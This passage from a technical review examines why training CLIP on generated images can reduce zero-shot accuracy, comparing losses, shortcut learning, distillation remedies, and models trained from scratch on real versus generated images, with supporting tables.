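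The released model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 66.6%. Training it on images generated from class names alone raised accuracy to between 69% and 70%, and adding more of these images did not raise it further. LoFT, guided by 16 photographs per class, reached 71.02% with 50,000 images and 72.24% with a million, while training on the 16 photographs alone gave 70.48%. On nine more specialised tests, the released model averaged 64.9%. Training on generated images raised the average to 67.9% with class names as prompts, 70.2% with captions of the photographs as prompts, and 84.7% with LoFT.

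LoFT's images were more recognisable than those generated from class names or captions, but less diverse. Its gains therefore can't come from greater diversity alone, and the details it copies from real photographs probably matter more. Diversity did matter in a separate test where Kim and colleagues changed little else. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on 500,000 images, and accuracy was 30.85% when each image was based on a single photograph and 45.41% when each was based on an equal mix of two.

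These results suggest that low variety probably did not cause the 18.7-point loss by itself. Images generated from class names alone are about the least varied that Stable Diffusion makes, yet training on them raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet because they showed the classes in the test. However, Kim and colleagues trained far fewer weights than Balestriero and colleagues probably did, which also limits forgetting.

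### What a collapse inside CLIP would look like

Another hypothesis is that CLIP itself collapses toward a generated style when it trains on generated images. This would change the vectors that CLIP gives to photographs, and it could do so in two ways.

In the first form of narrowing, CLIP's vectors spread over fewer directions than before, which researchers call dimensional collapse. CLIP could then lose distinctions it used to make, such as between a beagle and a foxhound. In the second, the vectors use as many directions as before, but more of their variation reflects style, such as the lighting, the polish or whether the picture looks like a painting. A photograph of a beagle would then lie closer to photographs of other subjects with the same look, and further from a drawing of a beagle.

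Training on a narrow set of images would not necessarily cause the first form, because the contrastive loss pushes images in a batch apart however similar they look. The second form seems more likely when prompts contain as many style words as DiffusionDB's, because the model can then achieve a low loss by separating images by style.

The effective rank of the vectors would reveal the first form. One version, RankMe, takes the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a matrix whose rows are the image vectors. These values measure how much the vectors extend in each direction. Then

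$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one accounts for 70% of the total and the other three for 10% each, RankMe is about 2.6. The maximum for a CLIP model with 512-number vectors is 512. A large drop on the same photographs after further training would indicate collapse.

Detecting the second form requires a test of how the vectors respond to style. One could measure the average distance between a class's photographs and its renditions in ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, then divide it by the average distance between photographs of different classes. If training on generated images raised this ratio, the vectors would depend more on style and less on the object, a change that could leave RankMe the same.

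The effective rank would be harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because studies disagree even about the starting point. *Topological Perspectives on Optimal Multimodal Embedding Spaces* (2024) finds that CLIP uses all 512 dimensions, whereas *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) finds that the effective dimension of both encoders is far below the full number, before training as well as after. Rank can also rise and fall within one run, as *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) reports for the language model BERT fine-tuned with a contrastive loss, so a single measurement at the end could miss these changes.

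A higher rank doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compares 30 CLIP architectures and finds that larger text encoders substantially raise the RankMe of both image and text vectors, even though they can lower zero-shot accuracy.

Balestriero and colleagues published their model's zero-shot accuracy but not its effective rank or its response to style. The model still classified half of the photographs correctly among 100 classes, which rules out the most extreme collapse, in which every photograph gets nearly the same vector. No one appears to have published either measurement for any CLIP model before and after training on generated images, so the hypothesis remains untested. Anyone with the weights saved after each epoch could make both measurements using only ImageNet's photographs and renditions, without further training.

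## How the loss function and the choice of trained weights change the damage

Popp, Metzen and Hein (2024), in *Zero-Shot Distillation for Image Encoders*, trained small CLIP-style image encoders on one set of generated images with several losses. Depending on the loss, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100 either fell by about 21 points or barely changed, so the images alone can't explain the damage.

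### One set of generated images, several losses

Popp and colleagues wanted an image encoder small enough to run in a car or a robot, so they trained a student model with 11 million weights to copy a larger teacher. The teacher was a ViT-B/32 image encoder with 86 million weights, trained on 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. The student first trained for one epoch on about 110 million real web images, learning to reproduce the teacher's image vectors, and then for 96 epochs on generated images of the test classes. The teacher's text encoder stayed frozen, so the vectors for the class names did not change.

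For ImageNet-100, they generated 1,011 images per class with a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They used a language model to vary the locations, colours, times of day and camera angles in the prompts.

One of the losses was feature distillation, which uses no captions. Write **s**<sub>i</sub> for the student's vector of image *i* and **t**<sub>i</sub> for the teacher's, both of length 1. For a batch of *N* images,

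$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{t}_i \rVert_2$$

An image whose two vectors have a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the loss. At a cosine of 0.99 it adds 0.14, and it adds nothing only if the vectors match exactly.

The contrastive loss is the same one CLIP uses, applied to the student's image vectors and the frozen text encoder's caption vectors. The captions were class names in a template, so repeated captions are a much bigger problem here than in DiffusionDB. In a batch of 256 pictures of 37 pet breeds, each picture shares its caption with about seven others. Popp and colleagues therefore also tried a class-name loss, which compares each image with one vector per class, so no caption appears twice.

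These are the results on ImageNet-100's real test photographs:

| Loss in the second stage | Trained on photographs (%) | Trained on generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (student after the first stage) | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Feature distillation | 81.8 | 74.0 |
| Contrastive | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Class-name | 87.7 | 52.4 |
| Feature distillation and class-name | 89.3 | 68.2 |

The contrastive loss raised accuracy by 12.7 points with photographs and lowered it by 21.1 points with generated images. The damage therefore required both generated images and a loss that used the class names. Repeated captions were not the main cause, since the class-name loss did just as badly. When Popp and colleagues added feature distillation to the contrastive loss, the student kept 74.2% accuracy with generated images.

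The 21.1-point loss is close to the 18.7-point loss in the DiffusionDB run, but the two runs are very different. Popp and colleagues trained for 96 epochs at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, 50 times the rate Roth and colleagues chose for continued pretraining. Their images also showed the classes used in the test, which should have made the task easier.

Training the student on generated images with the contrastive loss lowered its accuracy on three of four specialised tests, by 24.9 points for food, 4.7 for pets and 0.8 for flowers, but raised it by 19.2 points for cars. Feature distillation on the same images raised accuracy by between 16 and 37 points on each test.

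In another variant, Popp and colleagues kept the contrastive form but replaced the captions with the teacher's image vectors, so the student had to pick out the teacher's vector for the same picture from all those in the batch. This beat the ordinary contrastive loss by 13.8 to 40.8 points on the four tests and scored 2.6 to 10.6 points below feature distillation. Comparing pairs within a batch is evidently not very harmful in itself, but a class name is a much poorer target than a vector of 512 numbers.

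They also ran a linear probe on real photographs, a test that the DiffusionDB experiment lacks. For pets, a probe on the student's image vectors scored 81.6% before the second stage, 73.7% after contrastive training on generated pets, and 89.6% after feature distillation. Contrastive training had therefore removed information about the breeds from the image vectors, which a shift relative to the text vectors would not do.

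### How a contrastive loss rewards a shortcut

Popp and colleagues blame shortcuts. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, define a shortcut as a feature that is easy to learn and lowers the training loss, but may not be enough for the task on which the model is later tested. A generator can create one by accident. Suppose it nearly always draws beagles on green lawns and foxhounds in brown fields (the numbers here are made up):

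1. At first the model tells the two breeds apart by their build. A beagle image is more similar to "beagle" than to "foxhound" by 0.02. At a temperature of 0.01, that gives the right caption a probability of 88%.
2. The loss depends on this margin and not on what produced it. Responding to the lawn raises the margin just as well as responding to the dog. The lawn is also easier to learn, since it fills much of the picture and always looks alike.
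3. Once the lawn adds 0.06, the margin is 0.08 and the right caption has a probability above 99.9%. The gradient on the pair is now about 350 times smaller than at the start. The dog's build gets almost no further training, and updates for other pictures can erode the model's grasp of it without raising the loss.
4. The model then sees a photograph of a beagle in a brown field. The build adds 0.02 and the field subtracts 0.06, so the model answers "foxhound" with a probability of 98%.

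After contrastive training on generated images of pets, Popp and colleagues' student model scored 97.9% on new pet images from the same generator and 66.7% on photographs. With feature distillation, it scored 94.5% on the generated images and 87.5% on photographs.

Feature distillation leaves less room for shortcuts because the teacher's vector for that beagle reflects its build as well as the lawn. If the student responded only to the lawn, its vector would still differ from the teacher's, and training would continue to update the student.

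To test the explanation, Popp and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one training set, they added a coloured shape to each pet photograph, with a different shape for each breed. In a second, they generated pets against plain backgrounds, with one colour per breed. All scores below are on real photographs.

| Training images | Test photographs | Feature distillation (%) | Contrastive (%) | Both losses (%) |
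|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with shapes | Without shapes | 88.9 | 60.0 | 88.0 |
| Photographs with shapes | Shapes swapped between breeds | 88.0 | 48.7 | 88.0 |
| Generated, one background colour per breed | Ordinary | 84.4 | 24.3 | 81.2 |

Contrastive training on the photographs without planted shapes reached 88.0%, so the shapes lowered accuracy by 28 points. Photographs can therefore carry shortcuts too, though generated images may carry more because they vary less. When Popp and colleagues generated the pets from a bare "a photo of a ..." prompt, nearly all the pictures were frontal views of the animal's face. Compared with varied prompts, this lack of variety lowered accuracy on real photographs from 66.7% to 40.7% with contrastive training, but only from 87.5% to 85.9% with feature distillation.

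A mild version of the same narrowing appeared with ordinary photographs. Contrastive training on ImageNet-100 photographs improved accuracy on photographs but lowered accuracy on sketches of the same classes from 54.1% to 49.4%. Training on generated images lowered accuracy on the sketches to 34.0%.

Bleeker and colleagues added a shortcut to the data they used to fine-tune CLIP. They gave each photograph in two captioned sets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, its own number, drawn across the top of the picture and added to the end of its captions. They scored the fine-tuned models on matching photographs with captions, adding up six percentages for a maximum of 600. CLIP fine-tuned without the numbers scored 543.5 on Flickr30k and 447.5 on MS-COCO. CLIP fine-tuned with them got a perfect score when the test pairs also had numbers, but scored 436.2 and 149.4 when they did not, worse than CLIP with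 no further training.

The controls show when a feature becomes a shortcut. Adding numbers to only the photographs or only the captions did not harm CLIP. Adding the same number to every pair did not harm it either, which fits the earlier point that a look shared by all generated images does not help reduce the contrastive loss. The score fell further as the variety of numbers increased.

In DiffusionDB, style words could serve as the shortcut. Brushwork is easy to see, and a medium, an artist's name and a type of lighting may together distinguish one prompt from a few hundred others. Nobody has tested whether Balestriero and colleagues' model relied on them. A planted number is also a much easier shortcut to use than an artist's style, so these experiments show that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect was in that run.

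Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies. One makes the model reconstruct a description of the caption from the caption's vector, and the other disturbs the features the model currently uses to separate the pairs. Each recovered only about a quarter of the lost score on MS-COCO.

### Low-rank updates, restyling and weight averaging

Other remedies keep the contrastive loss and limit how the weights change. *Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (2023) compares several of them on OpenAI's released ViT-B/32, the same model used in the DiffusionDB run. The training set, SyViC, has 767,738 image-caption pairs. The images are 3D renderings of objects and people in simulated scenes, and a program wrote the captions from the simulator's records. The aim was to teach CLIP about attributes and relations, such as what an object is made of or which object is on the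 left.

Plain contrastive training on these pairs lowered average zero-shot accuracy over 21 tasks from 56.07% to 53.84%. That loss is small given that renderings don't look much like photographs and that the model trained on 4.6 million pairs over six epochs, more than twice the data in the first epoch of the DiffusionDB run. The main reason may be the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the rate Roth and colleagues used. However, an average over 21 tasks isn't directly comparable with accuracy on ImageNet-100.

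Low-rank updates, often called LoRA, leave the original weights frozen and train a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W^{*} = W + AB$$

If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 16, as in the SyViC paper, *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, so together they have 24,576 weights, about 4% as many.

For each rendering, SyViC's restyling step took a random frame from real videos of people and matched the frame's colours to the rendering's, so that the rendering would keep its original colours. A separate network then shifted the rendering's visual style partway towards the frame's.

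Weight averaging happens after training. Each weight of the final model is a mixture of its value before training and its value afterwards:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which training moves from 0.8 to 1.0, and its error is (θ − 0.8)² on the old task and (θ − 1.0)² on the new one. Training raises the old-task error from 0 to 0.04 and lowers the new-task error from 0.04 to 0. Averaging the two weights equally (α = 0.5) gives 0.9, where both errors are 0.01. The average keeps three quarters of the gain on the new task and undoes three quarters of the damage to the old one. This works because both error curves are smooth and bowl-shaped. If the error rose steeply somewhere between 0.8 and 1.0, the average could be worse than either end.

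The last two columns of the table show scores on tests of attributes, relations and word order, which the renderings were meant to improve. Each row adds one technique to the row above. Caption splitting lets CLIP's text encoder process long captions in pieces.

| Training | Zero-shot, 21 tasks (%) | VL-Checklist (%) | ARO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released CLIP) | 56.07 | 65.54 | 57.17 |
| Plain contrastive | 53.84 | 66.28 | 62.83 |
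| With caption splitting | 53.87 | 67.64 | 59.27 |
| With low-rank updates | 53.16 | 69.39 | 64.34 |
| With restyled images | 55.27 | 69.88 | 67.09 |
| With weight averaging | 55.72 | 68.16 | 63.76 |

Restyling recovered most of the lost zero-shot accuracy and also improved the other two scores. The captions and the loss function were the same, so the look of the renderings must have caused much of the drop in accuracy, which supports the distribution-shift explanation.

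Low-rank updates helped the model learn but did not protect its zero-shot accuracy, which was 0.7 points lower with them than without. They limit the rank of the change to a weight matrix but not its size, so even a rank-1 update can change every weight by a large amount. Xia compared full fine-tuning with low-rank updates on real images, across learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and concluded that drift in the model's vectors predicts the loss of transfer. The small number of trained weights may thus explain less of LoFT's success with generated images than it first seems to, especially since those images showed the classes in the test.

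Freezing the whole image encoder also gave a poor result. Combined with restyling, low-rank updates and caption splitting, it left zero-shot accuracy at 54.54% and the ARO score at 60.29%, both lower than when the two encoders were trained together. He and colleagues, by contrast, found that training only a classifier worked better than training the encoder, but training a classifier for fixed classes is a much simpler task than training a text encoder to represent relations.

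### Generated images that protect CLIP

Generated images can also prevent forgetting. In *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same sequence of eleven labelled datasets as Zheng and colleagues, who had protected CLIP with 100,000 reference photographs. Wu and colleagues replaced these photographs with 1,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each dataset. Each prompt was "a photo of a ..." completed with a class name from ImageNet or from a dataset the model had already learned.

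Before each new dataset, their method, GIFT, saves a copy of the model. During training, the old copy and the new model both score every generated image in a batch of *B* against every prompt. Let *P*<sup>old</sup><sub>ij</sub> and *P*<sup>new</sup><sub>ij</sub> be the softmax probabilities that they give prompt *j* for image *i*. The image half of the distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P^{\text{old}}_{ij}\,\ln\frac{P^{\text{old}}_{ij}}{P^{\text{new}}_{ij}}$$

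and the text half does the same with the prompts and images exchanged.

The earlier batch of a beagle, a foxhound and a teapot shows how the distillation loss differs from the contrastive loss. At τ = 0.07, the model gave the three captions probabilities of 64.6%, 31.6% and 3.7% for the beagle image. If training changed these to 90%, 8% and 2%, the image's contrastive loss would fall from 0.44 to 0.11, while its distillation loss would rise from 0 to 0.24. The distillation loss penalises a change even when the model becomes more confident in the right caption. The model can't learn a new dataset from this loss, so GIFT also trains on each dataset's photographs with an ordinary classification loss.

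GIFT also includes the contrastive loss on the generated pairs, at a quarter of the weight, and a penalty on changes to the model's weights, Σ *F<sub>i</sub>*(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>)². The factor *F<sub>i</sub>* is the squared gradient of the losses on the generated images, so the penalty is heaviest on the weights that most affect the old abilities.

| Method | Accuracy on datasets not yet reached (%) | Final accuracy on all eleven (%) |
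|---|---|---|
| Released CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Weight averaging | 52.3 | 77.7 |
| Simple penalty on weight changes | 61.0 | 75.9 |
| Penalty and contrastive loss on generated images | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| Penalty and distillation on generated images | 68.3 | 84.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues' full method | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| GIFT | 69.3 | 86.0 |

CLIP kept almost all of its accuracy on datasets it had not yet been trained on when it was trained with GIFT. Plain fine-tuning on aircraft photographs cut accuracy on Caltech101 from 88.4% to 67.1%. With GIFT, accuracy was 88.5%, according to the supplement to *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*.

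The contrastive-loss and distillation rows also compare two losses on the same kind of images. Distillation protected CLIP much better, but the contrastive loss helped a little too. The prompts in the contrastive run named ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they trained the model on a much broader range of objects than DiffusionDB's prompts would.

One result seems to contradict Popp and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues replaced their distillation loss with a penalty on the distance between old and new vectors, accuracy on datasets not yet reached in training fell from 68.9% to 64.0%, probably because both encoders were being trained. Popp and colleagues kept the text encoder frozen, so an image vector close to the teacher's also lined up with the right class name. In GIFT's training sequence, the text vectors drift as well, and a loss that treats each encoder separately does nothing to keep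 the image and text vectors aligned.

Generated images preserved accuracy nearly as well as photographs when used as the reference set for distillation. Accuracy on datasets the model had not yet been trained on was 69.0% with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 68.3% with 1,000 images generated from ImageNet's class names. With 3,000 of each, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Geng and colleagues found a far larger gap when the images were used to train CLIP to recognise aircraft. In distillation, a generated Airbus with its engines in the wrong place does little harm, because the new model only has to match the old model's output for it.

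The guidance scale also made little difference. The supplement reports 68.2%, 68.9% and 68.5% at scales of 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5, and suggests that with so few images, the variety of class names matters more than variety within a class.

Wang, Kim and Betke (2025), in *LoRA-Loop*, tried to improve GIFT by adapting the generator. After each dataset, they trained low-rank updates for Stable Diffusion on two photographs per class, then generated eight candidates per class and kept the one that best matched its prompt according to CLIP. Final accuracy on the eleven datasets was 86.0%, against 85.4% in their rerun of GIFT. Wu and colleagues originally reported 86.0% for GIFT, so the gain is no larger than the difference between the two GIFT runs.

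With the weight penalty switched off, they got a final accuracy of 88.1% by replaying eight stored real photographs per class and 85.9% by replaying images from the adapted generator. Accuracy on datasets the model had not yet been trained on was about the same, at 68.8% with photographs and 69.0% with generated images. Photographs are better for remembering a specialised dataset, but they have no clear advantage for keeping CLIP's general abilities.

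Two other methods combine generated images with a few photographs and change the loss to account for the difference between them. In *Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance* (2025), each batch contains as many photographs as generated images, and a weight λ sets how much the photographs count. At λ = 0.8, an error on a photograph counts four times as much as the same error on a generated image. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) groups similar photographs and generated images into clusters and penalises differences between the model's predictions within a cluster. This should discourage the model from learning shortcuts that exist only in the generated images, because they would make its predictions differ between similar photographs and generated images.

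### What the remedies cost in learning

A method that prevents all change in a model also prevents forgetting, so each remedy must also be judged by what the model still learns. The table gives the change in percentage points when one ingredient is added or swapped. In the SyViC rows, "old abilities" means zero-shot accuracy on the 21 tasks, and "new learning" means the ARO score. In the GIFT rows, "old abilities" means accuracy on datasets the model has not yet been trained on, and "new learning" means final accuracy on all eleven datasets.

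| Change to the training | Old abilities | New learning |
|---|---|---|
| SyViC: add low-rank updates | −0.71 | +5.07 |
| SyViC: add restyling | +2.11 | +2.75 |
| SyViC: add weight averaging | +0.45 | −3.33 |
| SyViC: freeze the image encoder | −0.73 | −6.80 |
| GIFT: add distillation to the simple weight penalty | +7.3 | +8.8 |
| GIFT: copy the original CLIP instead of the latest model | +0.2 | −4.9 |
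| GIFT: copy an equal average of the two | +0.7 | −3.4 |

Weight averaging preserved a little zero-shot accuracy but lost about a third of the gain on ARO. In the eleven-dataset sequence, it still left accuracy on datasets the model had not yet been trained on 17 points below the released CLIP's. Restyling and distillation caused no loss on these measures. The distillation figure slightly overstates how well the method learns new datasets, because final accuracy also depends on how well the model retains earlier ones. On the last dataset in the sequence, which no later training could affect, plain fine-tuning reached 81.1% and GIFT 80.9%.

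The accuracy lost to feature distillation depends on the teacher. On photographs of flowers, Popp and colleagues' student reached 68.4% with feature distillation and 90.6% with the contrastive loss. The teacher scored only 72.9%, so a student that copied it could not do much better. If the released CLIP were its own teacher, the loss would start at zero and the model would not change, whatever the images. Feature distillation alone could then have kept CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-100 at 77.7% through eight epochs of DiffusionDB, but the model would have learned nothing from the two million images.

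## CLIP trained from scratch on generated images and on mixtures

In the DiffusionDB run, CLIP could lose old abilities while it learned from the new images, so the result combines both effects. A model that starts from random weights has no earlier abilities to lose. If two such models share an architecture, settings and captions, but one trains on real images and the other on generated ones, any gap between them comes from the images. This comparison measures how much a model can learn from generated images, not how quickly training on them reduces the accuracy of a model that is already good.

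### From one million to 371 million captions

Fan and colleagues, whose classifiers showed the cost of high guidance scales, also made this comparison with CLIP. They took captions from LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web, and gave each caption to Stable Diffusion as a prompt. One ViT-B/16 trained on the captions with their original web images and another on the same captions with generated images. A third had both images for every caption and saw one of them, picked at random, at each step. All the models trained for 32 epochs, and the three at each size had identical settings. These are their zero-shot accuracies, in percent:

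| Captions (millions) | 15 datasets: generated | 15 datasets: real | 15 datasets: both | ImageNet: generated | ImageNet: real | ImageNet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 25.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| 256 | 46.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 54.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
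| 371 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |

With two million captions, as many pairs as DiffusionDB-2M holds, CLIP models trained on generated and on real images had the same accuracy on ImageNet because both had too little training data. As the data grew, the model trained on generated images fell behind. At 371 million captions, it trailed by 11.1 points on ImageNet and by an average of 16.9 points on the other 15 datasets.

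In the table, the model trained on 371 million generated images was about as accurate on ImageNet as the one trained on 64 million real images, a ratio of about six generated images to one real image. On the 15 datasets, it did slightly worse than the model trained on 16 million real images, so matching that model would take more than 23 generated images per real one.

Fan and colleagues' largest generated-image model had never trained on a photograph, yet it correctly classified 55.7% of ImageNet's test photographs among 1,000 classes. Balestriero and colleagues' model started from OpenAI's released weights and ended at 50.4% on a test with only 100 classes. The models aren't closely matched, since Fan and colleagues used far more images and a ViT-B/16 instead of a ViT-B/32. Still, training only on generated images does not by itself limit CLIP to 50% on a 100-class test. Something more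 specific, such as the art prompts, the guidance scales or the training settings, probably caused much of the loss.

Training on both the web image and a generated image for each caption helped most when captions were scarce. With one million captions, a model trains on the same picture 32 times, and a second picture for each caption probably slows memorization. With hundreds of millions of captions, the web images already provide plenty of variety, and the benefit disappears.

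### The datasets with the largest shortfalls

The averages hide large differences between datasets. At 371 million captions:

| Test | Generated (%) | Real (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 26.2 | 75.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 51.9 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| RESISC45 (aerial views) | 39.3 | 66.6 | 65.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 20.6 | 42.8 | 46.7 |
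| Flowers | 45.5 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| Pets | 79.6 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 41.5 | 50.1 | 56.8 |
| Aircraft | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs, 10 classes) | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. The generated-image model was nearly as good as the real-image model on STL-10 but 42 points worse on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned what a ship looks like. The obvious difference is that CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels wide, while STL-10's are 96. A web crawl contains thumbnails and blurred snapshots, whereas Stable Diffusion makes large, clean pictures, so a model trained only on its output is trained on few poor ones. Mixing in real images nearly removed this distribution shift in picture quality.

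The aircraft result looks reassuring only because both models did badly at the task. Some other low scores are unstable. On EuroSAT's satellite images, the generated-image model scored 15.1% at 64 million captions, 8.0% at 128 million and 28.8% at 371 million. The 8.0% score is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

At the largest size, training on both real and generated images matched training on real images alone on average, but accuracy was 6.7 points higher on textures and 5.4 points lower on flowers. A single test like ImageNet-100 could therefore show a loss, a gain or no change from the same mixture.

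### Captions, guidance and the match between them

Fan and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from images that don't show what their captions describe. *StableRep* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of such mismatches, which teach CLIP to connect a word with the wrong thing. Stable Diffusion often drew an ordinary shark when the caption asked for a hammerhead. For the caption "Andrex Puppies On A Roll", the original web image showed Andrex brand toilet paper, but the generator drew puppies.

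Tian and colleagues also measured how the guidance scale affects CLIP. They generated a picture for each of the roughly ten million captions in CC12M, another web collection, and repeated this at several scales. CLIP trained on the real images reached 40.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. With generated images it reached:

| Guidance scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
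| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | 22.9 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 30.1 | 25.0 | 21.6 | 18.8 |

Fan and colleagues found little difference between scales of 1.25 and 2.5 on the same captions, so the steep decline begins above 2.5. When CLIP was trained from scratch on images generated from web captions, which rules out forgetting, it scored 15 to 21 points below CLIP trained on real images at scales of 6 to 10, and about 5 points below at the best scale. The high scales that DiffusionDB's users chose may therefore have contributed more to the 18.7-point loss than the use of generated images itself. Tian and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much the high scales contributed.

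### Why a linear probe flatters these models

*StableRep* is better known for finding that a model trained on 20 million generated images was more accurate than CLIP trained on 50 million real ones. Accuracy was measured with a linear probe, and the two models used different loss functions.

StableRep uses the fact that a generator can draw the same caption many times. Each batch holds six pictures for each of about 1,365 captions, and the loss pulls pictures of the same caption together. For one picture, let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the softmax probability that the model gives to picture *j* as its match among all the others in the batch. The target *p<sub>j</sub>* is 1/5 for each of the five other pictures of the same caption and 0 for the rest. The loss is

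$$L = -\sum_j p_j \ln q_j$$

The loss reaches its minimum, ln 5 or about 1.61, when the model divides its probability equally among those five. Training uses the captions only to group pictures that belong together, so the model has no text encoder and cannot do zero-shot classification.

StableRep, trained on images generated from CC12M's captions, reached 73.5% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.3% for CLIP trained on the real images. A variant called StableRep+, which adds the usual image-text loss, also reached 73.5% when trained on 10 million captions with two generated images each. CLIP trained on 50 million real image-caption pairs reached 72.9%.

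A model trained on generated images looks better when tested with a probe than with zero-shot classification, because the probe learns from labelled photographs and can adapt if the model gives photographs unusual vectors. Zero-shot classification can't adapt in this way, and it also exposes errors in the text encoder, like the one about Andrex.

The size of the difference is clear when researchers apply both tests to the same models:

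| Comparison | Probe: generated (%) | Probe: real (%) | Zero-shot: generated (%) | Zero-shot: real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, CLIP on CC12M captions | 67.8 | 70.3 | 34.9 | 40.2 |
| *SynthCLIP*, 8.8 million pairs each | 71.7 | 76.7 | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| *SynthCLIP*, 30 million generated against 8.8 million real | 75.0 | 76.7 | 30.5 | 33.6 |

In *SynthCLIP*, the model trained on 8.8 million generated image-text pairs kept 93% of the probe accuracy of the model trained on real data, but only 55% of its zero-shot accuracy. The probe figures are averages over nine datasets, and the zero-shot figures are for ImageNet.

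Methods that train without captions lose even less. Tian and colleagues trained five of them on generated and real versions of the same collections. On CC3M, the smaller collection, three methods scored 1.6 to 5.2 points higher by probe when trained on generated images than on real ones, and the other two changed by half a point or less. SimCLR, which matches altered copies of one picture, did best at guidance scales of 8 and 10, where CLIP did worst. Their explanation is that SimCLR gains from cleaner images and loses little from reduced variety because it never compares two pictures of the same thing.

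### Generating the captions too

*SynthCLIP* trained CLIP models on pairs in which both the image and the caption were generated. The researchers started from a list of 500,000 concepts, including ordinary nouns and names such as "Eiffel Tower". The language model Mistral 7B wrote captions of at most 15 words around each concept, and a sampling step kept common concepts from crowding out rare ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated images from the captions at a guidance scale of 2. The comparison models were trained on 3 million and 8.8 million real pairs.

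The main claim, that 30 million generated pairs match 8.8 million real ones, rests on the average relative change over five measures. Compared with the real-data model, the generated-data model was 4.8% better at finding the right photograph for a caption and 7.5% better at finding the right caption for a photograph. It was equally good at classifying from a few labelled examples, 2.2% worse on the linear probe and 9.2% worse on zero-shot accuracy. The average is a 0.2% gain. Even with more than three times as many pairs, the generated-data model had lower zero-shot accuracy, the measure that also fell in the DiffusionDB run.

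Some of the zero-shot gap probably comes from the choice of subjects. Limiting the concepts to about 40,000 that appear in real CC3M captions raised the ImageNet accuracy of a model trained on three million generated pairs from 9.5% to 12.6%, while a random 40,000 concepts gave 9.2%. Web captions seem to favour the kinds of things that benchmarks test, whereas a list meant to cover everything includes many other things. The wide list did help on ten classes whose names never appear in the real captions, such as "sundress" and "sandcastles". On these classes, the generated-data model scored 60.0% and the real-data model 44.2%, with 8.8 million training pairs each.

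The wording of the captions mattered even more than the concepts. When the captions came from the fixed templates used for zero-shot classification instead of a language model, image retrieval fell from 33.9% to 2.9%, because the model had nothing to learn from sentences that differ only in one noun. In another test, replacing CC3M's captions with machine-written descriptions of the same real images improved the linear probe by 6.5 points but lowered zero-shot accuracy by 2.5 points. Generated text can therefore also raise one measure while lowering the other, even without generated images.

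### Behaviour under difficult conditions

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, compared Fan and colleagues' CLIP, trained on 371 million generated images, with a CLIP trained on 400 million real pairs. They tested properties besides accuracy on clean photographs.

The generated-image model was much easier to fool with adversarial changes, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the model. Singh and colleagues used a standard attack that makes one such change per photograph. On ImageNet, the real-image model fell from 68.3% to 8.8% and the generated-image model from 55.1% to 2.4%, so they kept 13% and 4% of their accuracy, respectively. The generated-image model was also more vulnerable to ordinary damage such as noise and blur, which fits its poor results on CIFAR's small pictures.

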